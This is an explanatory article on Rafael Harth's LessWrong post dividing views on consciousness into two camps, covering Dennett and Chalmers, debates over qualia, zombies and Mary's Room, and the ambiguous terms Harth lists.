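# Rafael Harth's two camps in the LessWrong debate over consciousness

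## What Harth's post says: two camps and one disagreement about evidence

Rafael Harth proposed the two-camp model in July 2023 to explain why conversations about consciousness so often fail. His post, *Why it's so hard to talk about Consciousness*, appeared on LessWrong, an online forum that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on rationality and artificial intelligence. According to the model, people's basic intuitions about consciousness fall into two clusters, and most miscommunication happens when someone from one cluster tries to get through to someone from the other.

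Harth is an independent researcher working on a sequence of posts about consciousness. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-making fund in the effective altruism movement, paid for research related to the post. Harth mentioned at the top of an earlier version having read every LessWrong post and comment section tagged "consciousness". That reading is the main evidence for the two-camp model. Harth ran no survey and published no counts, so the claim that there are exactly two clusters rests largely on Harth's impression of how one community argues.

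Qualia (singular: quale) are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. Whether the word means anything beyond the brain's handling of information is part of the dispute. The "hard problem", named by the philosopher David Chalmers, is the question of why physical processes in the brain are accompanied by experience at all. Chalmers would consider it open even if neuroscientists completely explained how a brain tells red from green, directs attention and produces speech. The meta-problem is the question of why people think and say that they are conscious. Because it concerns beliefs and behaviour, it looks like a problem for ordinary cognitive science. Illusionists hold that consciousness with special felt qualities only seems to exist, and that the meta-problem is the one worth solving. Realists hold that felt experience exists and is not merely something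 we are disposed to report.

### A conversation that goes nowhere

Harth opens with an invented exchange between two people, here called the believer and the sceptic. The believer says that consciousness obviously exists, and the sceptic agrees and starts describing how several distant areas of the brain take part in the same processing. The believer interrupts to say that they meant qualia, not the computation. When the sceptic asks for a definition, the believer replies that qualia are a primitive and cannot be defined, but that the sceptic surely knows what the word means, which the sceptic does not.

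The believer then tries "non-material experience stuff". If this means something that breaks the laws of physics, the sceptic understands it and rejects it. The believer replies that qualia are perfectly compatible with physics, which leaves the sceptic confused again. Asked whether they have experience, the sceptic reports having internal representations and some access to them, and lets the believer decide whether that counts. Finally, the believer asks the sceptic to separate, in thought only, the information a state contains from how it feels to have that information, and says that the feeling is the quale. The sceptic cannot see what there would be in addition to the representations, or what it would mean for there to be anything.

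Harth notes that such exchanges can turn ugly, with the sceptic calling the believer unscientific and the believer calling the sceptic wilfully obtuse. The invented exchange shows why both accusations are easy to make. Nearly everything the believer offers is either a near-synonym of "qualia", which helps only someone who already has the idea, or a claim about physics, which the believer withdraws as soon as the sceptic takes it literally. The sceptic wants a definition in terms of something else, which the believer thinks is impossible.

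### The two camps

Harth puts the sceptic in Camp #1 and the believer in Camp #2 (Camp 1 and Camp 2 from here on). People in Camp 1 think of consciousness as a high-level phenomenon with nothing special about it, many steps removed from the basic laws of physics, like a piece of software or the appeal of Mozart. For them, solving consciousness means solving the meta-problem, which is to trace the full causal chain that ends with people uttering the sounds "kon-shush-nuhs". They think this would explain all the hard observable facts without complicated metaphysics, and they regard the suggestion that something is left to explain as speculative or unscientific.

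People in Camp 2 are convinced that experience exists in a fundamental way, but they disagree about what it is. Some postulate a non-material substance that pushes matter around, while others accept that nothing operates outside the laws of physics. They all believe that experience needs explaining, that it remains a conceptual mystery even if it is compatible with physics, and that the full solution may have a metaphysical part. A person can therefore be in Camp 2 without being a dualist, someone who believes that mind and matter are separate kinds of thing.

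Harth wrote these descriptions after readers had trouble with his first ones. The original text said that Camp 2 theories range "anywhere from hardcore physicalist accounts to substance dualists", and described Camp 1 as satisfied once we know why people keep making the sounds. One reader, a materialist who expected science to explain consciousness in the usual way, concluded that he was in Camp 2, because he was a physicalist and did not think that explaining talk about consciousness was the same as explaining consciousness. Harth answered that this reader was a central example of Camp 1, because if people talk about consciousness because of some property of their brains, solving the meta-problem includes identifying that property and its physical implementation. Harth rewrote both descriptions, adding the words about the full causal chain and removing "physicalist", saying that people do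 not agree on what it means. A second reader complained that the text did not separate a felt lack of explanation from a claim about what exists. Harth then put the conceptual mystery and the possible metaphysics in separate sentences.

Harth says that people who know about the two camps will see them everywhere, and that a single comment is often enough to show which camp its writer belongs to. He says apparent exceptions usually come from well-read people, who may have learned to phrase things so that both camps can follow. This explanation may be right, but it makes the model harder to refute, because anyone who seems to fit neither camp can always be explained as a skilled communicator.

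### The headache

Harth does not claim to fully explain why the camps exist, but he thinks they disagree about what counts as evidence. His argument begins with a friend, John, who tells you that he has a headache. An explanandum is something a theory has to explain, and the obvious one here is that John has a headache. A safer one is that John told you he has a headache, since he may be lying so that you will leave him alone. Harth sets aside the possibility that you hallucinated John, since that kind of doubt does not divide the camps.

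So far everyone can agree. Now suppose the headache seems to be yours.

For Camp 1, what needs explaining is only slightly more than the statement "I claim to have experienced X". Harth added "slightly more" after a commenter, wilkox, pointed out that people have fuller access to their own states than a one-sentence report conveys. On this view, if we can explain exactly why you, as a physical system, produced those words, there is nothing left to explain. An apparent experience is an output of the brain's modelling, and such outputs can be wrong. Harth condenses this into the axiom that you should treat your own claims of experience as you treat everyone else's.

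For Camp 2, your evidence for your own headache differs from your evidence for John's. You had to infer John's headache from what he said, but you perceive your own directly and cannot be wrong that it exists. What needs explaining is "I experienced X", rather than the claim to have experienced it. In Harth's phrase, this camp treats experience as "epistemic bedrock".

If this is right, it explains the deadlock in the invented dialogue. Suppose a finished neuroscience could trace the signal from the blood vessels of the head through the cortex to the muscles of the tongue. Someone who wanted to explain the report of a headache would have everything they asked for, while someone who wanted to explain the headache itself would know why the sufferer said "headache" but could still ask why it hurt. The two could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the explanation was complete.

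The post also explains why each camp finds the other silly. Camp 1 argues that people have declared fire, then intelligence, then life metaphysically special and been wrong every time, so they are probably wrong about consciousness too. Camp 2 argues that any evidence against the primacy of consciousness is self-defeating, because it has to arrive as a pattern in somebody's consciousness. On this view, even a physicist has to look at a screen to read a result, so science ultimately predicts future conscious states.

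Neither argument does much to rebut the other. The history of fire and life is good evidence against adding new ingredients to the world whenever something is puzzling. But the puzzles about fire and life were mostly about things anyone could observe, such as burning and growth, and Camp 2's main objection is that experience is not public in that way. Camp 2's argument is about the order in which we come to know things. What we know first need not be basic in nature, and we may describe it incorrectly.

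Harth guesses that the split comes from a deeper difference in what people take themselves to be. Someone who identifies with their body or brain, or with the program the brain runs, will probably be in Camp 1, while someone who identifies with the stream of conscious states, or with a witness of that stream, will probably be in Camp 2. Harth calls this pure speculation and says the two-camp pattern does not depend on it.

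### Dennett and Chalmers

To see whether the camps exist outside LessWrong, Harth asked the language model GPT-4 for the two most popular academic books on consciousness. It usually named *Consciousness Explained* (1991) by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and *The Conscious Mind* (1996) by Chalmers. Harth reasoned that if the division were universal, the market should have produced one leading book for each camp, and it had. This is a weak test, because two famous books on opposite sides show only that the opposition is real and well known, which few philosophers would deny. They don't show that most other positions belong to one camp or the other.

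The contents of the books are better evidence, because each author takes an explicit position on the headache question. Dennett gives a chapter to a method he calls heterophenomenology, roughly the study of experience from the outside. The investigator collects what subjects say about their experiences and treats it like a novelist's account of an invented world. The subject has the final word on what that world contains, so if she says she saw a purple cow, there was a purple cow in it. When the account is complete, the investigator asks which of its elements correspond to anything real, such as events in her brain. People are supposed to apply the method to themselves as well, which in Harth's reading makes it a restatement of the Camp 1 axiom.

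Chalmers disagrees at this point. In the introduction to *The Conscious Mind*, he writes that he has tried to convince himself that experience is an illusion and cannot do it. When he is absorbed in an orange sensation, he says, explaining how he discriminates the colour and acts on it still leaves the experience unexplained. He concedes that he cannot prove this and must at some point appeal to intuition, but he thinks proof is the wrong thing to ask for because we know consciousness more directly than anything else. *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* contains his replies to 26 commentaries on his original paper about the hard problem, including one by Dennett.

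Harth (2023) treats the pairing more fully in *Consciousness Discourse*, a sequence that includes the post and a review of Dennett's book. In the review, Harth objects that Dennett presents heterophenomenology as neutral ground. Dennett argues that a science of consciousness must proceed from the third-person point of view because all science does. A Camp 2 reader will answer that this throws away the one piece of evidence that matters before the inquiry has begun. Dennett voices the opposition through a character called Otto, but Otto never disputes the method. He points to some inner state, and Dennett explains it away every time. Harth had met readers who agreed with the book at once or said that it finally made the subject clear, but none who said that it had changed their mind. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is what one would expect if the book mainly gives Camp 1 readers words for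 what they already thought.

The book's discussion of the colour phi phenomenon shows how far the disagreement reaches. An experimenter flashes a red dot and, a fraction of a second later and a little to one side, a green dot. Viewers report a single dot that moves and changes colour on the way, before the green dot had appeared. Dennett considers two explanations. On the "Orwellian" one, the viewer first experienced a stationary red dot and the brain then rewrote the memory. On the "Stalinesque" one, the brain altered the scene before it reached consciousness, so the viewer only ever experienced the false version. Viewers can press a button for the red dot before the green one appears, which seems to count against the Stalinesque explanation, but its defender can reply that the press was unconscious. Dennett concludes that no possible observation could distinguish the two explanations and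 that there is no fact about which is true. This fits his Multiple Drafts Model, on which the brain holds many versions of an event at different times and places and none of them is the official, conscious one.

Harth does not accept the conclusion. A computer program can set a variable to 7, wait a thousandth of a second, set it to 42 and print it. The output is the same as if the value had always been 42, but the memory cells did hold a 7. In the same way, a brain could have registered a stationary dot and then overwritten it. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who infers identical histories from identical reports. It is weaker against Dennett, because he allows the defenders of both explanations to agree about every event in the brain and differ only over which of those events was the experience. The two camps disagree about whether that leaves the defenders anything to differ about.

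### Research, and later changes to the text

The division affects how scientists study consciousness. An equation is a sensible goal when studying the motion of planets, but not when studying the appeal of Mozart. Integrated Information Theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with the integrated information of a physical system, supplies an equation. It takes a system's possible states and the probabilities of moving between them, and produces a mathematical object that is supposed to be the system's consciousness, with a number for how much there is. If Camp 1 is right, no such precise object exists and the approach is close to useless. Global Workspace Theory (GWT), a family of theories on which information becomes conscious when it is broadcast widely across the brain, is mostly a body of experimental results, and Harth points out that those results stay interesting even if Camp 2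 is right. Camp 1 work therefore appeals to both camps, unlike Camp 2 work. Harth advises anyone writing from Camp 2 to say so at the start, and above all not to assume that every reader already agrees there is a mystery.

Harth revised this part of the text repeatedly. In an early version, Harth mistakenly called formalising a high-level property the smaller error. A reader noticed that the Mozart example showed the opposite, and Harth now calls it "a much bigger mistake". Harth also cut a passage that modelled the brain as a graph and a section on the moral stakes of the dispute, "Why it matters". On 14 January 2025, Harth added a section on terminology to warn that words such as "functionalist" mean incompatible things to different people.

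In a later self-review for LessWrong's annual review of older posts, Harth endorsed every claim in the post. Harth's only doubt was whether real exchanges from the forum would have made the point better than the invented one, but Harth did not want to hold up a particular person as a bad example.

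## Do the camps have different experiences, and can one be wrong about one's own?

Harth assumes that a headache is much the same for people in both camps, and that they disagree only about what it is evidence for. Carl Feynman proposed in the comments that the experiences themselves differ. He wrote that some people have qualia and others, including himself, do not.

### People without qualia

Feynman is always the sceptic in conversations like the invented one that opens Harth's post. He can say when something looks red and remember that something looked red yesterday, but he finds nothing further that is hard to explain. To anyone who thinks qualia are too obvious for a person to lack, he replies that people's mental faculties differ in ways that amaze them when they describe their experiences to each other. Some people see nothing when they imagine an object, some cannot rotate an imagined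 object to see its back, and some have a continuous inner narration. If people with and without qualia assumed that other minds work like their own, they would talk past each other much as Harth describes.

Mitchell_Porter, a commenter who believes in qualia, asked Feynman what happens when he hallucinates a colour. Feynman said that nothing red is there but that there is an experience of redness, which he explained as his brain lying to him, as it does when it hides his blind spot. TAG, another defender of qualia, replied that an experience of redness is exactly what a quale is. TAG thought Feynman expected the strange word to mean something strange, when it is only an unfamiliar term for something familiar. TAG added that Feynman could know what a quale is without believing that qualia are non-physical, just as people knew what they meant by "the Sun" for thousands of years before anyone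 understood it as a fusion reactor.

Feynman accepted that he has qualia if the word means only sensation. But he suspected that people mean more by it, because they keep asking him to separate the information in an experience from what the experience feels like, which he cannot do. To him, they are the same. TAG thought that most people can separate them: if Alice describes a taste to Bob, Bob gets the information without the taste. The commenter green_leaf added that people on morphine report knowing they are in pain without feeling it. Feynman could accept both examples and keep his position. Bob's brain is in a different state from Alice's and holds much less information about the taste, so the taste example does not show that Alice's own state has two parts.

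This exchange stalled where Harth would predict. Feynman treated his experience of redness as a report from his brain that might be false, while TAG treated it as something Feynman plainly had, whatever the explanation turned out to be. These different attitudes are enough to explain the deadlock, without supposing that their experiences differ.

Another commenter offered a less drastic hypothesis, that everyone has qualia but some people lack whatever mechanism makes qualia seem to need a special metaphysical explanation. Because people nearly always introduce qualia as mysterious and ineffable, someone who finds their own sensations unmysterious will not recognise them as qualia. Such people may never have introspected in the right way, or their everyday picture of the mind may happen to match some reductive explanation, correct or not. Feynman said that he had done plenty of introspection,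 but he agreed with the main idea once he had replaced "qualia" with "sensations". He said that what he called sensations plus qualia was what the other commenter called qualia plus the extra mechanism.

That concession leaves little of the original disagreement. Both now hold that everyone has sensations and that something in some people's minds makes sensations puzzling to them. They still disagree about whether this is part of the experience or a reaction to it, and neither suggested a way to find out.

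Harth also doubted that the experiences differ. He argued that experience is a low-level property, that judgments about experience are high-level ones, and that people vary far more in high-level properties. For example, it would be very surprising to meet someone who found red more similar to green than to orange, but not to meet someone with odd ideas about the meaning of life. This is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that experience is low-level. If experience is a high-level product of the brain, as Camp 1 believes, there is less reason to expect it to be uniform.

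Some comments also suggest that experience varies more than Harth's example implies. A red-green colour-blind commenter, espoire, sees red and green as very different colours, but a single patch in a laboratory looks red or green seemingly at random. Shown a red patch beside a green one, espoire sees one of each, with about even odds that they are the wrong way round. Espoire also often feels no hunger and has collapsed without knowing why. Under Harth's review of Dennett's book, a reader reported seeing only two separate dots in the colour phi demonstration, which is meant to look like one moving dot. Harth replied that he had heard this from so many people that he wondered whether the phenomenon existed or the website showed it badly. Still, espoire has no trouble with the idea of qualia, so unusual experience does not by itself make a person a sceptic.

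One commenter wondered how far Camp 1 correlates with aphantasia, the lack of mental imagery, and Eli Tyre pointed out that this could be tested. Nobody followed up with a study or data. A correlation would fall well short of confirming Feynman's hypothesis, because his claim is about ordinary seeing. People with aphantasia cannot picture a red square with their eyes closed, but they see one when it is in front of them.

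Mitchell_Porter came to think that Feynman's scepticism was a philosophical doctrine with no special cause in his perception. Feynman had said that the brain also concocts properties, kinds of object, people's beliefs and the passage of time. Mitchell_Porter called this "Democritus Syndrome", after the Greek philosopher who held that only atoms and the void are real and that colour exists by convention. Feynman replied that he first failed to understand qualia in 1981 or 1982, as an undergraduate in Ned Block's philosophy of mind class, and arrived at his no-qualia theory in the 1990s. He came to the wider scepticism only in 2016, after reading Kantian philosophy and a novel by Adam Roberts. If he remembers correctly, the wider scepticism cannot have caused his failure to understand qualia, though a general habit of mind may have caused both.

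### Zombies

A philosophical zombie is an imagined creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves the same way, but has no experience. Signer, a commenter who argued with people on both sides, asked Feynman whether he could imagine one.

Feynman at first took a zombie to be a creature that lies about its feelings, and said this would be a ridiculous way to build an organism. Ape in the coat corrected him, explaining that a zombie says it sees blue for exactly the same physical reasons as a person does, so no separate cause makes it pretend. Feynman then found the idea absurd, since he thought of someone without consciousness as asleep or in a coma. Signer asked him to imagine a body that behaves normally while its owner feels as if in a coma. Feynman could not, because he would have to feel unable to stand while standing up whenever he needed to. He took this as more evidence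 that his mind works differently.

Signer argued that the laws of physics do not seem to rule out our world being a zombie world, but did not claim that zombies exist. By contrast, you could in principle calculate from those laws that most impossible things, such as talking unicorns on Earth, do not arise. Tslarm, another participant, concluded more modestly that if people can imagine behaviour without experience, the two are at least different concepts, even if they always occur together.

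The usual objection on LessWrong, which solvalou took from an essay by Yudkowsky, is that zombies would argue about qualia too. They would write many books about an inner life that none of them had, with no coherent reason to do so. Signer replied that their reasons would be physical and that the zombies would simply be wrong. *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends a stronger claim. It argues that a race of creatures like humans but without experience would end up talking about the "mysterious redness of red", even without assuming at the start that they claim to have experience.

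If that is right, what people say about qualia is poor evidence of who has them. This is a problem for Feynman, who believes other people have qualia because they have often told him so and he does not think they are lying or deceived. It is equally a problem for people who can't find qualia in themselves and take this as evidence that they have none.

### People who changed sides

Ape in the coat disliked Feynman's hypothesis, saying that it confuses not believing in qualia with not having them, and that people change their minds. They used to be a subjective idealist, someone who thinks that reality is fundamentally mental, and are now a reductive materialist. "Did I lost my qualia in the process?" they asked. When Feynman asked whether they felt like they had qualia, Ape in the coat said that it depended on the definition. They said they have qualia in the sense of ordinary felt perception,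 and expect that Feynman does too, but think that nobody has ever had the irreducible, non-physical kind.

An anonymous commenter in Camp 2 asked whether anyone had moved from Camp 1 after noticing qualia that had been there all along. Satron said that this was almost exactly their story. They used to regard qualia as magical thinking and are now firmly in Camp 2, though they said that only their understanding of the other side had changed, not their experience. The commenter suspected that Satron had merely redefined a word, as some people do when they reconcile free will with determinism. Satron disagreed, saying that they used to think qualia could be reduced to something else and now think qualia are fundamental. They had come across the Mary's Room thought experiment and were surprised that their answer to whether Mary learns anything new was an emphatic yes.

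Before hearing of illusionism, FlorianH had what they called an epiphany, which moved them strongly towards Camp 1. They have since devised dozens of thought experiments in its favour. They say that their day-to-day experience has not changed and that emotionally they are still almost entirely in Camp 2.

Two people's memories of their own conversions are weak evidence, but they count against the idea that the camps generally disagree because their members have different experiences. If Satron had qualia while denying them, other people in Camp 1 may be doing the same, though the reports don't show that Feynman is. It is also unclear how much either person's intuitions changed, which matters because Harth's camps are clusters of intuitions. FlorianH changed their conclusions but kept most of their intuitions, while Satron may have had a Camp 2 intuition all along that nobody had drawn out.

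However, a commenter who leans towards Camp 2, responding to Harth's review of Dennett, described physically demanding, repetitive or painful situations in which they were awake but "just" existed, without their usual sense of qualia. They thought someone who lived mostly in that state would talk like a member of Camp 1. This suggests that attention may affect how obvious qualia seem, although the commenter was recalling rare episodes.

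### The headache you have now

The dispute between wilkox and cubefox grew out of the comment that led Harth to add "slightly more" to what Camp 1 has to explain. Wilkox, who is squarely in Camp 1, pointed out that John's claim is speech, whereas you can believe you have a headache without telling anyone. A theory then has to explain why you formed the belief. Wilkox said you know your own states better than John's for the mundane reason that your neurons connect to each other and not to anyone else's. Wilkox added that you could still be wrong, since someone might have implanted the memory of a headache.

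Cubefox replied that everyone knows memory is unreliable, and that the interesting case is a headache you are having now. Wilkox thought you could in principle be wrong even about that, because enough rewiring or magnetic stimulation might make a brain reliably produce the thought "I don't have a headache" whenever it met some agreed physical definition of having one.

Cubefox thought the idea that people can be wrong about their own experiences went against common sense. It would allow a doctor to tell a patient complaining of a terrible headache that he may be sure of it but perhaps has no headache at all. Cubefox could not remember ever discovering that a pain they were feeling was not there. Cubefox also rejected the suggestion that the evidence is really the belief that one has a headache, because a belief is a mental state too, and people would then be infallible about their beliefs.

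Signer described a case in which the doctor would be right. Suppose he has connected the neurons that detect your headaches and produce your thoughts about them to the neurons that generate a headache in somebody else. You would be certain that you had a headache, but the headache would be the other person's. The case works if a headache belongs to whoever has the neurons that generate it. Cubefox could say that if it hurts, you have a headache, wherever the signal comes from. Signer shows how a physical system could detect a pain without having it, but a Camp 2 reader will want an argument that the hurting happens where the headache is generated rather than where it is detected.

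The claim that people cannot be wrong about their present experience is also narrower than it sounds. Harth told the commenter torekp that, according to Camp 2, one cannot be wrong about the experience itself but can make mistakes when describing it. Memory is another problem. One commenter, who played a concert while blackout drunk and remembers only half of the set list, wondered whether they had no qualia for the rest or had merely forgotten them, and whether anyone could ever tell. Another, gilch, noted that we may be unable to report on an experience, even to ourselves, before a memory of it has formed. If so, cubefox's certainty covers a very short time, and any report of the experience already depends on memory, which is fallible.

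Wilkox then agreed that you cannot be mistaken about your own current experiences. Wilkox argued that a belief about conditions at the centre of Jupiter can be false because it is about something, whereas an experience is not about anything and so cannot be false. Cubefox objected that fears and hopes are about things and are as hard to explain as pains. Cubefox thought beliefs were also as hard to explain as experiences, and that only utterances were easy to explain, because an utterance is a mouth movement caused by nerves, like a complicated reflex.

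Wilkox compared a belief to the state of an autopilot. An investigator may want to know why an aircraft's rudder suddenly swung hard over. After disconnecting the autopilot from the rudder, the investigator can still ask why the autopilot formed a false model of the aircraft, and the answer will be the same kind of physical explanation. Cubefox said this would explain only the neural correlate of a belief, the brain activity that goes with it, which a zombie would also have. Wilkox saw no difference between the activity and the belief except in how people use the words, and agreed with Dennett that zombies are inconceivable.

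Their discussion ended at a point that does not quite fit Harth's account. Harth says the camps differ over whether one can be wrong about one's own experience, but here a member of Camp 1 conceded that one cannot, and the disagreement continued. Wilkox thought that they differed less about what needs explaining than about what it would mean to explain it. Harth could explain this, since someone who takes experience as basic will naturally want more from an explanation. But then whether a person thinks they can be wrong about their experience is a poor test of which camp they are in.

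### Mary's Room

In 1982, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision, including what happens in people's brains when they see red. One day she leaves the room and sees something red. If she learns something, there was a fact about seeing red that the physical facts did not give her. This would count against physicalism, the view that everything is physical.

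Physicalists often reply that a description of a brain state does not put the reader into that state, so they would expect Mary to be surprised. To illustrate this, wilkox imagined that Mary has a sister, Sue, whose brain has a "Simulation Centre" that turns technical descriptions into vivid images. From the same black-and-white books, Sue can work out what blue looks like and see it. Mary cannot, which wilkox thought was an ordinary limitation of human brains. TAG objected that Sue's ability does not amount to an explanation, since for all anyone knows, her visualisation runs on "non physical pixie dust".

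TAG agreed that a description does not put Mary into the state, but asked why she should need to be in it. She could know everything about nuclear fusion or photosynthesis without either happening inside her. If she studied heart attacks, she would know everything except what having one feels like, which TAG called a quale. Experience therefore seems to be the only thing that one must undergo to understand fully.

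Signer's counterexample was riding a bicycle. Mary could know all the physics and physiology of cycling and still fall off, and nobody concludes that cycling is non-physical. TAG accepted that she would fall off but did not see why knowing how to do something should be the same as knowing what something is like. Signer claimed only that both are hard to get from a description, not that they are the same. The bicycle example counts against TAG's claim that experience is the only exception. It is weaker against Jackson's argument, which requires Mary to learn a fact, because a new cyclist gains a skill. To answer Jackson, Signer would have to show that Mary also gains only a skill, or something else that is not a fact, when she sees red for the first time.

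Signer preferred to treat whether Mary gains knowledge as a matter of definition. Seeing red changes her brain, physics predicts the change, and people can choose whether to call it knowledge. TAG answered that definitions prove nothing about the world, since calling a tail a leg does not give a dog five legs. People first identified water as the wet stuff in rivers and lakes, and could define it as H2O only after chemists had explained it. In TAG's view, Signer was defining experience as neural activity before anyone had such an explanation.

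TAG therefore accused Signer of circular reasoning, because saying that the physical description captures everything about Mary's situation assumes physicalism, which the thought experiment is meant to test. Signer replied that if Mary's Room is supposed to refute physicalism, a physicalist may assume physicalism and check whether anything in the story contradicts it. If nothing does, the refutation fails. Signer argued that ruling out this assumption would itself assume that physicalism is false. TAG said that readers should assume neither view and ask what would happen to Mary.

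Signer and TAG were each partly right. If physicalism is consistent with Mary's Room, the thought experiment does not refute it, but physicalism could still be false. Signer said they were attacking only the argument, and TAG conceded that Mary's Room is not a proof. They still disagreed about how much weight to give the strong impression, shared by Satron and many others, that Mary learns something. Signer expected a physical account of the brain to explain that impression away. TAG took it as a reason to think that something was missing, and said that a real explanation would make zombies unimaginable and predict new qualia from a description of a brain. Signer thought this standard was too high, since nobody expects an explanation of fire to produce fire.

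The dispute between Signer and TAG fits Harth's account best. Signer saw no reason to start from a model that contains experiences, and denied even that "we experience experiences as experiences". TAG answered, "Of course we do."

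## Does the division sort people correctly?

Signer and TAG are easy to place. Other commenters are a harder test of the model because they did not know which camp they were in, or they chose one and Harth told them they belonged in the other.

### Physicalists and Searle

Harth rewrote his descriptions of the camps because the originals puzzled Ape in the coat, a materialist. Ape in the coat had marked every phrase they agreed with and found some in each description. They expected consciousness to turn out to be something like an encoding that carries signals from the body to whatever part of the brain does the planning.

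Harth thought they were "quite obviously" in Camp 1, and Ape in the coat accepted the verdict after the rewrite.

They then asked how anyone in Camp 2 could be a physicalist. Harth replied that by "physicalist" he meant someone who adds no causes to the laws of physics, and guessed that this covered well over 80% of Camp 2 on LessWrong. This definition even covers Chalmers, who thinks that extra laws determine which physical processes come with experience, but that these laws never change what matter does. Another option is dual-aspect monism, which holds that experience and brain activity are one process looked at in two ways.

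Ape in the coat had never seen "physicalist" used this way. In the more usual sense, which is the one that matters for Mary's Room, a physicalist thinks that the physical facts are all the facts, and Chalmers denies that. A physicalist in this stricter sense can still be in Camp 2 if they think that experience is physical but that we lack the concepts to understand how. They differ from Ape in the coat mainly in how much they expect neuroscience to explain, which looks more like a difference of degree than a gap between two clusters.

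Another reader proposed the philosopher John Searle's biological naturalism as a third position. Searle holds that brain processes cause consciousness but that consciousness is not reducible to them, because it exists only from the first-person point of view. He compares it to the wetness of water, which no single molecule has. Harth put this view "squarely in Camp #2", since anyone who gives consciousness its own kind of existence belongs there. A third commenter thought the comparison counted against Searle's view, because wetness shows up in surface tension and viscosity, which molecules fully account for even if the calculation is too hard for us. The view that consciousness is like wetness would then belong in Camp 1.

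Harth's placement of Searle follows from his definitions, and Ape in the coat came to agree with where Harth had placed them. But in both cases Harth was applying categories he had invented himself. A stronger test would have several readers sort the same comments independently and check whether their answers matched.

### One question or several?

Ape in the coat suspected that Harth had combined two questions: whether there is a hard problem, and whether reality is in some sense mental (idealism). Harth answered that the camps were probably the most informative single division anyone would find. He thought asking people about the hard problem would work fairly well, though not as well as the camps. Asking about idealism, he thought, would be "a disaster" because nobody agrees on what it means. He also said that polls could settle the matter.

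TAG thought Harth had made Camp 2 too extreme, and wanted to separate belief in qualia from belief in anything non-physical. Not all of Dennett's opponents think qualia are fundamental or indefinable. Some may think only that qualia exist enough to need explaining. A rainbow is a kind of illusion, but to explain it, people first had to accept that they seem to see one. Someone in the comments rewrote Harth's opening dialogue along these lines. When asked to define qualia, the believer in the new version mentions the look of a sunset and the taste of chocolate, but never "non-material experience stuff".

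This kind of believer is much harder to distinguish from a member of Camp 1. GeorgeWilfrid, who called himself "pro-qualia", defined a quale as a sense perception, whatever its physical basis. Ape in the coat fully accepted this definition and expected neuroscience to explain qualia in that sense. Under Harth's revised text, members of Camp 2 can accept the laws of physics but must still believe that experience exists "in a fundamental way". That leaves no obvious place for someone who insists that qualia are real and expects them to reduce to something else.

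Lorec objected that a person's intuition about consciousness is independent of the theory they favour. FlorianH, for example, devises arguments for illusionism but remains emotionally in Camp 2. Harth can accept this, because he calls the camps clusters of intuitions. But it makes his sorting less reliable, since a comment usually shows its writer's conclusions and may show little about their intuitions.

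Torekp, who jokingly claimed to be in "camp 1.5 + 3i", thought the dispute was only about how to describe experience. On this view, even illusionists agree that people experience things. Harth disagreed, citing Dennett's claim that there is no fact about exactly what a person experiences. People in Camp 2 generally think there always is such a fact, even if we report it badly, and some think the right technology could reveal it. Harth also pointed out that some illusionists draw moral conclusions from their view, which would be odd if the dispute were only about description.

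Torekp replied that a person's own judgment might help make a description true. When a guest says "tea, please", the request is part of what makes it true that the guest freely drinks tea, and the guest really does drink it. Similarly, an experience could be real even though the subject's judgment partly determines what it was like. Torekp admitted that by this point it was hard to say whether the dispute was verbal. The position is still coherent, and it falls between the camps because it treats experience as real but not as fully definite before anyone judges it.

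### Five ambiguous words

Some of these disputes arise because the two sides use the same words differently. The terminology section of *Why it's so hard to talk about Consciousness* covers the five words Harth considers most troublesome. He recommends "epiphenomenalism" as one substitute, meaning the view that physical processes produce experience but experience has no effect on them.

| Word | Meaning in Camp 1 | Meaning in Camp 2 | Harth's advice |
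|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | A high-level computational process | A fundamental property of the universe | Make the meaning explicit |
| Emergence | A process resembles the things we call conscious closely enough to deserve the name | Experience appears under certain conditions because of a law of the universe | Avoid it, specify "weak" or "strong", or say "epiphenomenalism" for the Camp 2 meaning |
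| Materialist | The laws of physics fully describe how the universe behaves, and illusionism is true | The laws of physics fully describe how the universe behaves; sometimes also that the universe is unconscious by default | Never use it |
| Qualia | An annoying, ill-defined concept that confused people keep bringing up | Consciousness | Use it only with a Camp 2 audience |
| Functionalist | Someone who finds it reasonable to describe consciousness as a functional property | Someone who thinks that a functional description settles whether a system has real experience | Say "realist functionalism" in Camp 2, and drop the word in Camp 1 |

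Harth does not say which camp uses which meaning of "materialist", and people in either camp could accept the bare claim about physics. He considers "functionalist" the worst of the five terms because nearly everyone assumes it has one meaning. He thinks it could reasonably describe both Dennett and Giulio Tononi, the creator of IIT, since IIT works from an abstract description of a system. Yet Tononi is trying to measure something Dennett does not believe in.

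Euan McLean ran into this problem in late 2024 with a sequence of posts against computational functionalism. The opening post, *Two flavors of computational functionalism*, defines the view as the claim that a thing is conscious if and only if it runs a particular kind of program, and that the program fully encodes its experience. McLean had once believed this, but now tentatively bet that it was wrong in the way Newtonian mechanics is, as a useful but incomplete framework.

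In *Is the mind a program?* (2024), McLean argued against a practical version of the claim, which says that a computer small enough to fit on Earth could simulate a brain in real time, without the finest detail, and have the same conscious experience as that brain. McLean objected that the brain evolved under no pressure to keep its software separate from its hardware, whereas engineers have reason to separate the two. A simulation of only firing neurons leaves out molecules such as ATP, which supplies cells with energy. Adding ATP means also adding the ion channels, electromagnetic fields and fluctuations in heat that affect it, so the program keeps growing.

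Steven Byrnes replied that functionalists don't usually believe anything so strict. If the manager of his building set the basement thermostat to 20.1°C instead of 20°C, he argued, the tiny difference in his brain's temperature would eventually change his thoughts, but the mind and the consciousness would still be his. Byrnes had taken "the same conscious experience" to mean the same kind of experience, and thought it obvious that no simulation would reproduce every thought in order.

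Harth told McLean and Byrnes that they were talking past each other. McLean was arguing against people who think consciousness is a real, well-defined thing that computation produces, but Harth counted Byrnes among the functionalists in the Camp 1 sense, who think there is no such thing to produce. McLean agreed that this was probably a large part of their disagreement.

Byrnes found the diagnosis only "kinda helpful". He thought that realists would also accept that random noise affects the brain and that no practical simulation could copy the noise exactly. Harth answered that a simulation could have similar noise of its own, and that McLean was really arguing against the claim that the simulation's consciousness would be similar to the brain's. Some of the disagreement was therefore about the word "same", which is ambiguous in either camp. The two-camp model explains why McLean's argument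 had little bearing on what Byrnes believed, but not why Byrnes thought that realists didn't believe the claim it attacked either.

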